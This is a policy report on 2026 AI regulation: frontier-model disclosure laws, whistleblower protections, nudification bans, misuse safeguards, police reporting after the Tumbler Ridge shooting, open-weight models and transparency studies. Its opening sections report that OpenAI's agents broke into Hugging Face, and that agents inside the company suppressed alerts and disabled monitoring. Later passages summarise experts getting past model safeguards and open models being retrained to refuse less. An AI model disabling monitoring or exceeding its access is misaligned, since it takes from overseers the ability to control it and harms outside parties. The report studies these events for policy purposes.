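OpenAI's announcement on 21 July beat all these deadlines and contained far more than the short description the states require. A report to any of the three states would have been exempt from public records law, so the public would have had to wait for an annual summary with the names removed. These summaries are due to start in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the victim, so if OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might not have learned whose agents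 had attacked it.

California eventually turned to older laws. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the disputed practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

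Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That case may fit SB 53's deception category better than the breach does, because the agents were in use rather than in a test. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

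### Who can report a danger from inside

Employees may notice a danger long before their company's leaders do, as OpenAI's internal team did in May. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to fix the problem, but not reports to journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law.

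Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden of proof matters because a company can nearly always find another reason to fire someone.

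The California legislature dropped contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections late in the process. The law therefore does not protect an outside specialist who spends three months testing a model for weapons knowledge, even though she may understand its dangers better than most employees. The EU's general whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers contractors as well as employees.

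The Senate-passed version of the Illinois bill gives whistleblowers much the same protection as California's law and also lets employees report to the state's emergency management agency. It omits California's rule on the burden of proof. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law.

### Audits and fines

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. California's SB 53 does not require one, although an earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030. The delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

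In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the audit's result. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits. According to Rewind 93.5, legislators clarified the rules on auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information after several groups, including Senate Republicans and Anthropic, raised concerns.

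The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, but need not judge whether the framework is any good. A developer that promised very little could therefore pass. Under the EU code, signatories must generally have qualified outsiders test the model itself for systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if they cannot find suitable evaluators. The Commission can also order its own evaluation.

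California's legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. The American limits apply to each violation, so repeated failures could cost more, but one fine is unlikely to change a large developer's plans. The developer may worry more about the publicity or a court finding that it misled the public. In each state, only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

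### What companies may keep secret

American developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The AI Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets it receives.

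Some of this secrecy is sensible. A full account of how a model broke through a company's defences could help criminals if it were published before the weaknesses were fixed. In its first announcement, OpenAI promised more detail on the vulnerabilities once its investigation was complete. California's legislature similarly justified keeping incident reports out of public records by arguing that publication might threaten public safety or hamper the response.

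But the developer decides what to black out, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a detail was removed because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. Other companies may also need the missing details to avoid the same accident. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, wanted OpenAI to share far more, "so we can learn from it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that no single company could solve AI safety by working in secret.

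One way to reconcile the two is to let a trusted outsider see what the public cannot. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. That gives readers some reason to trust a redacted document. But Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew, and when, so they could not settle what the company should have done after its team's observations in May. METR has since called for independent investigations that trace such behaviour to its causes in training. According to The Decoder, these could take weeks or months and would require much deeper access.

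Illinois will give auditors the right to see the unredacted versions of published documents. They also audit compliance with the rule on redactions, so they could report a company that blacked out more than necessary. The attorney general, who enforces the law, is entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

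## How do laws try to stop people misusing AI?

The frontier laws mostly govern what developers document and report. To stop people from using AI to do harm, legislators have also tried punishing the person, banning the tool, requiring companies to build in safeguards, and requiring companies to tell the police about dangerous users. They wrote much of the law on the first two in response to fake nude pictures.

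### Punishing the person

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. According to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the criminal provision took effect immediately. The maximum sentence for an image of an adult is two years in prison. FOX 9's *Nudification deepfake tech could be banned in MN under new proposed bill* reports that Minnesota passed a deepfake law in 2023 with sentences of up to five years.

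Laws like these don't restrict the software, so a film studio can keep using an image generator that a man elsewhere uses to humiliate his former girlfriend. But they work only if the victim finds out who did it, and the federal crime is publishing the picture, not making it. In 2025 CNBC reported on a Minnesota man who had used a website to make sexual images of more than 80 women. He had apparently not shared them, so the women had no obvious crime to report. The threat of prison also does little to deter someone who plans to die in an attack.

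### Banning the tool

Minnesota has banned "nudification" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, in force since 1 August 2026, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person or doing it for them. It also bans advertising such services. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

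The law exempts software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so a conventional photo editor doesn't become illegal because someone uses it to fake a nude. The legislature was mainly concerned with services that anyone can use in seconds.

Parts of Minnesota's nudification ban are very broad. It makes no exception for consent, so a service could break the law by altering a woman's picture at her own request. The law takes its definition of intimate parts from the state's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh. Read literally, the ban might cover a clothes shop's tool that shows customers in realistic swimwear. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* warns that the law may face free-speech challenges because it regulates access to software rather than the harmful conduct itself. xAI has since sued to block the law.

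xAI also gave European legislators a reason to look beyond specialised apps. In January 2026, people used its general-purpose chatbot, Grok, to generate millions of sexualised images of women and children without consent, according to Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. A ban on products designed for undressing people would have missed Grok.

The EU's ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or material showing child sexual abuse. It applies to systems sold to make such material and to systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). For a general image generator, the ban works more like a duty to take precautions, though Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators,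 called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" (European Parliament, *AI Act*).

Minnesota's law has no defence for companies that take reasonable precautions, so a company could owe far more there than in the EU. If Minnesotans tried a million times to nudify pictures with a general image generator, and its safeguards stopped 99.9% of the attempts, 1,000 would still succeed. The company could owe up to $500 million under Minnesota's law. In the EU, it might owe nothing if its safeguards counted as reasonable, but regulators and courts still have to decide what that means.

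The Take It Down Act's rules for platforms deal with pictures that are already online. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must remove an intimate image, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to FTC (2026), an announcement by the US consumer protection regulator. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. The rules help victims whatever tool made the picture, but a whole school could see it within two days. Someone can also post a slightly altered copy, and the victim may then have to make another request. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful pictures in good faith, so a cautious platform will probably take down almost anything it receives a complaint about.

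| | Minnesota HF 1606 | EU ban | Take It Down Act, platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 19 May 2026 |
| Who must comply | Owners of websites, apps and software | Makers of AI systems and organisations that use them | Platforms that host users' content |
| Main duty | Don't let anyone nudify a real person | Don't sell or use systems for this purpose, or sell them without reasonable safeguards | Remove the image within 48 hours of a request |
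| Main exception | Tools that require real skill | Systems with reasonable safeguards, if not meant or used for this purpose | None for AI-made images |
| Highest civil penalty | $500,000 per access, download or use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $53,088 per violation |

The EU's AI Act exempts personal use, so its ban does not apply to a boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home. A separate EU directive requires member countries to make sharing such pictures a crime by June 2027. None of these rules is easy to enforce against an anonymous website in a country that won't cooperate, though a court order may lead payment companies and app stores to drop the site.

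### Building in safeguards

Legislatures can ban nudification apps because they have few legitimate uses, but they can't sensibly ban every model that can answer questions about viruses or computer networks. Governments instead rely on developers to stop these models from giving dangerous information to people who would use it to cause harm.

The simplest safeguard is to train a model to refuse certain requests, and many developers add separate software that screens questions and answers. But it is hard to tell what a user intends. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people bring up violence in ChatGPT for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons. A crime writer and a poisoner may send the same question, so a model strict enough to stop every poisoner would also refuse the writer.

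Refusals work badly alone because a user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Companies therefore also monitor accounts. If they closed the account after ten attempts, the chance would fall to just under 10%. (Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failures.)

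Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules between February 2024 and the autumn of 2025, including an organised crime group apparently based in Cambodia. But someone who loses an account can open another or use a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes people who use several companies' models at different stages of one operation, so each company may see only a harmless-looking part of it.

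Vetted access means that a company checks who its customers are before its AI helps them. The check matters because an engineer testing her own hospital's network needs much the same help as someone who wants to break into it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model offered in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This lets a company keep the public version strict and still help defenders. However, it favours large institutions, because a volunteer who maintains free software used by thousands of companies may find it hard to prove that she is a defender. An approved laboratory may also employ someone dangerous.

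Tests with these safeguards switched off show how much depends on them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports one such test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which almost any criminal could afford. A real company should be harder to attack, because nobody was defending the simulated network and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start.

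The institute has also tested AI safeguards. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had got past those of every system they tested, but that doing so was becoming harder. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Such safeguards should stop most casual misusers, but a skilled and patient group might still get through.

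Few laws specify how strong such safeguards must be, and the laws on frontier AI largely let developers set their own limits. A fixed legal standard would stop a company from weakening its protections to win customers, but legislators would struggle to write one that was still sensible a year later.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then an educational assistant and five pupils at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

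O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system flagged the killer's account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. After the police named the killer, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system meant to detect banned users who return.

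CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the troubling posts included scenarios of gun violence. In a lawsuit filed in California on 21 September, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders declined, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). No court has tested this claim, and the province hasn't seen the conversations, which OpenAI refused to hand over, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). The company is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

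O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. She wrote that work on the new criteria took place "several months ago", which may mean before the shooting, but she did not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for such a review in March. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that he wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Sam Altman later apologised to the town.

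British Columbia's lawyers rely on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. No court has yet applied this duty to an AI company. A therapist knows her patient and has been trained to judge such threats, while a reviewer at OpenAI sees fragments of a stranger's conversations. But if the province's account is right, OpenAI's staff recognised the danger, and a phone call would have taken very little effort.

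### Ninety true reports and 10,000 false ones

A legal duty to report would cover every user, not only the one who later killed people. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious violence, and an automated test flags 90% of those 100 and 0.1% of everyone else. It would find 90 dangerous people, miss ten, and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Even though the test seems accurate, fewer than 1% of the people it flags would be dangerous.

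A second check greatly improves the odds. The table assumes that human reviewers keep 90% of the dangerous cases and dismiss 99% of the false alarms. In the last row, the company instead sends every flagged name to the police, who already have a worrying record on half of the dangerous people and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
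| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the automated test | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged, then kept by human reviewers | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| Flagged, and already known to the police | 45 | about 100 | 31% |

The last row is similar to the best argument for reporting in the Tumbler Ridge case. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said after the attack that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once taken away guns, which they later returned. OpenAI presumably knew none of this, and the police didn't know about the chats. The chats and the police history were each weak evidence alone, but together they might have prompted another visit.

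The drawback is that the police would receive the names of about 10,000 harmless people, perhaps with their private conversations. Some would be novelists, and others teenagers writing something vile about a teacher they would never hurt. Sending an armed officer to the home of someone in distress can be dangerous for that person, and people who expect such a visit may stop confiding in anyone.

Heavy fines for failing to report dangerous users would make false alarms more common. A company afraid of being fined could loosen its test until it caught 95 of the 100 dangerous users but flagged 1% of the harmless ones. It would find five more dangerous users than before and flag about 90,000 more harmless ones.

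Companies already report child sexual abuse to clearing houses. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews reports and passes them to the police. A violent conversation is at most a clue to a future crime, unlike an abusive image, which is usually evidence of a crime in itself. A clearing house could still be useful for threats, because trained staff could dismiss most false alarms before the police saw a name. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, says that Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed a similar arrangement in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations.

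### What Canada proposed

In February, Canadian ministers warned OpenAI that they would legislate if it didn't improve its safety procedures quickly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). On 10 June the government introduced House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which would require the operator of a regulated chatbot to file a safety plan describing the criteria it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify the police of a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill would not require a company to report anyone, and a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

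The plan would also have to include how many times the company notified the police and in what circumstances, though the public version would leave out the circumstances. These figures could help the regulator decide what to ask, for example if one company reported 5,000 users in a year and a similar one reported three.

A separate clause requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt anyone, including themselves, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a person. That might calm someone who is wavering, but it would not warn a potential target such as a school.

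British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI. Civil libertarians think the bill already goes too far. The Epoch Times' opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies will read the disclosure duty as encouragement to hand over sensitive chats that the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. The words "if any" make this pressure fairly weak, but after Tumbler Ridge a company may not want to report that it made no disclosures.

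The bill was still in committee in early December. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts that the committee will take up amendments in the new year, and the government has a majority, so it can decide which ones pass. Members could still add a duty to report, preferably with a threshold high enough to keep false alarms manageable.

### Models that anyone can download

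Nearly all these safeguards assume that a company controls users' access to the model. But some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. The developer can't check who these users are, see what they ask the model or cut off their access. Users can also retrain their copies, which can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can't recall the copies.

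Laws differ in how far they cover such models. Canada's Bill C-34 covers only chatbots that communicate over the internet through a public website or app, so it would not cover a model running on someone's laptop. Minnesota's ban could apply to a website that offers a nudification model for download, but once a user has the file, that user is probably the one who "owns or controls" the software. The EU ban applies to open-source systems, though officials would have to find a developer or distributor they could fine.

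Downloadable models have usually lagged behind the best closed ones in capability. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 report put the gap at roughly four to eight months. If that still holds, a dangerous ability limited to vetted users today could be freely available next year, and defenders would have only those months to fix their weaknesses.

There is still a good case for leaving these models open. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can study the weights directly, and a small firm can build a product without fearing that its supplier will raise prices or withdraw the model. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines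 and other existing technology. They found too little evidence to measure it for most kinds of misuse. In July 2024 the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration likewise concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended continued monitoring. Both assessed much weaker models than those of late 2026, so their conclusions may be out of date, but marginal risk is still the right thing to measure.

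Some protections can be built into a model's weights, so they remain when the weights are shared. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, some at the UK AI Security Institute, removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. Extensive attempts to retrain the model failed to teach it the subject, and the filtering barely affected its other abilities. However, the model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and the researchers tested only fairly small models. Filtering would also be a poor defence against hacking, because training a model to write and repair software teaches it much of what an attacker needs.

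## Do disclosure duties change what AI companies do?

Most of the frontier laws, and parts of the chatbot laws, assume that companies behave better when others can see what they do. For this to work, the company has to produce accurate information, and someone able to judge it has to read it. That reader needs a way to act, such as suing, opening an investigation or buying from a competitor. The company then has to change its conduct as well as its documents.

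Disclosure will rarely change a company's conduct if any one of these four steps usually fails. For example, if three steps each worked 90% of the time and the fourth only 10%, independently of each other, disclosure would change conduct in about 7% of cases. Doubling the fourth step's success rate would help more than making the other three perfect.

A company may also find and fix a fault while preparing a disclosure, even if nobody reads it. Outsiders can rarely see this, so studies of published documents probably miss some of the benefit of disclosure duties.

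### New York City's law on hiring software

Researchers have studied one AI disclosure law in detail, New York City's Local Law 144. The city passed it in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. It covers software that scores or recommends job candidates. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for race and gender bias every year, publish the results, and post a notice with the job advertisement.

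The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio. Suppose a program recommends 30 of every 100 men who apply and 18 of every 100 women. The ratio for women is 18/30, or 0.6. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require the employer to act on such a result. The employer could publish the ratio and keep using the program, but a woman who was rejected might cite the ratio in a discrimination suit, which is also a reason not to publish it.

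For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). These low numbers do not prove that any employer broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. The investigators could not tell whether an employer that posted nothing had no such software, had decided that its managers made the real decisions, or was breaking the law.

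Few people could use what employers did publish. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on a joint study with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. The city told Columbia News Service in September 2024 that it had received no complaints (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). Rejected applicants usually don't know that software screened them, so they have little reason to complain. The law did make some employers more cautious about using these tools, as the article's title suggests.

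The number of published audits grew slowly. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits and about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

These studies describe the law's first sixteen months. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, according to AI Audits USA, a website that tracks the law. A more careful reading of the companies' disclosures could therefore reveal more possible breaches, but the agency still had trouble when an employer disclosed nothing.

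The city has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Better inspections should help, but not much if employers can still decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply.

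The frontier laws leave companies less room for this because they set thresholds for computation and revenue. Outsiders can often look up a company's revenue but usually cannot check how much computation it used for a model.

### How much AI companies reveal

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have measured the openness of AI companies since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough, such as the energy it used for training. The researchers ask each company to submit a report, gather the information themselves if it refuses, and let companies respond to the scores before publication.

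| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall in 2025 looks worse than it was because the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Those four averaged about 22 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

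Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published how much computation and energy went into its model, but it did not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

The 2024 edition is the best evidence that outside pressure can produce new information. After the researchers asked companies for reports, each company published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several also set up internal procedures for responding to the index. But companies could stop cooperating at any time, and many did, which is a fair argument for a legal duty.

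Companies that signed the EU's code for general-purpose models scored slightly higher on the index in 2025 than the others. The code may have raised their scores, or companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign it. The index also predates California's SB 53 and its law on training data, both in force since January 2026, so it is more useful as a baseline for those laws than as evidence of their effects. Because the index measures what companies disclose rather than how they act, IBM's top score of 95 does not mean that its models are safer than those of Anthropic, which scored much lower.

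Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally prefer to break California's training-data law, because an honest answer could expose it to a copyright or privacy suit. The penalty is probably up to $2,500 per violation. A court would have to count at least 600,000 violations for the penalty to match the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid to settle one copyright case in 2025.

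### Safety frameworks since SB 53

SB 53 gave safety frameworks legal force, so outsiders can now accuse a company of breaking the law if it departs from its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of this within weeks. According to Fortune (2026), the group claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards its framework required. AllMind, a news aggregator, says OpenAI replied that the safeguards were unnecessary because the model could not act on its own for long periods.

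The dispute was about how to interpret OpenAI's own framework, and the Midas Project could not take it to court itself. The attorney general later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

Companies can also rewrite the promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared successive versions from seven of them. Companies gave some explanation for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes in total. They didn't mention 118 of these changes in their explanations. For another 134, they named the general subject without saying what had changed or in which direction. A reader who relied on the explanations would therefore have missed the substance of 64% of the changes.

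Across all the revisions Zhu traced, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and three-quarters of these weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. Their explanations of the changes failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

In one revision, Google DeepMind changed its danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave a doubling of the pace as an example, while the new one referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress. The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without the number, it is much harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

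SB 53 does not seem to have made revisions easier to follow. Companies failed to identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five after, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect. xAI published no explanation for any of its revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes. SB 53 requires a justification for a "material modification" but does not define the term, so Zhu's count does not establish that xAI broke the law.

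Zhu relied heavily on Claude, a model made by one of the companies in the study, to classify the changes, and nobody else checked the classifications by hand. Repeated runs produced very similar classifications of which changes were material, but less similar ones of whether a company had properly announced them. The finding that many changes go unannounced therefore seems more reliable than the exact percentage.

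SB 53 may still have had some effect. Anthropic now publishes a separate compliance framework, which follows the law's wording on revisions and adds an itemised list of changes. But the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list against them.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator can test claims that the public has to take on trust. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

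METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If AI is speeding up its own development, governments and the company's safety staff have less time to respond to each new model.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed.

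| Source | Who could read it | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|
| Public risk report | Anyone | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private risk report | Anthropic and METR | Best estimate just under 2, probably too high, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" |
| METR's calculation from the private report | Anyone, from November | One leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 |

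The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

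However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public still can't see it. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

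That table is much more useful than an unexplained redaction. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a figure of 1.3 or 3 from the same material, and neither would have surprised METR. The figure depends heavily on judgement, and readers have to trust that of one team.

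The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. The review's older terms allowed Anthropic to veto it, but the company redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal report, so they had less confidential information to reveal than colleagues who spent eleven weeks with the company's data. Still, wide access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so.

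It is harder to tell whether these reviews changed anything at Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a new threshold for automated research and new arrangements for reviewing such reports among the changes since February. On 10 November, five days after METR published its criticism, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's criticism may have prompted some of these steps, but Anthropic's models were also improving quickly, and the company might have taken the same steps anyway.

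METR's access also depended on Anthropic's consent, which SB 53 does not require developers to give. An evaluator that publishes embarrassing findings may lose future access.

### Ways disclosure can go wrong

Critics of disclosure laws worry that companies will treat them as paperwork. New York's hiring law lends some support to this worry, since an employer can publish a poor impact ratio and continue as before. The usual remedy is an independent audit, which Illinois requires, but New York's hiring law requires audits too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the New York rules left auditors to decide much of the detail, including how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who sees only what the client hands over may do little more than check the paperwork, though auditors in Illinois will at least see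 the redacted material.

Disclosure laws can also encourage weaker promises. If the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, a careful lawyer will want to change "will" to "may". Zhu's figures don't show that SB 53 has had this effect, since weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions before the law took effect and 72% in those after it. But companies were already loosening their frameworks when they faced no fines, so the worry is reasonable. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, which would still let a company lower its standards, but only if it disclosed the change.

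Selective disclosure is hard to punish. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter a company from inventing a test result but is less likely to deter one from publishing a true statement and leaving out the doubts behind it. Anthropic's statement about a factor of two would probably not be found false, and a prosecutor who called it misleading would need the private report to prove it. The attorney general could go to court to get such documents, but would first have to suspect that something was missing.

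Secrets that would help attackers are not the only ones that deserve protection. If Anthropic published exactly how it uses AI to speed up its research, competitors could copy the methods, and the whole industry might develop AI faster than anyone can make it safe. Redacting those details also protects the company's commercial lead.

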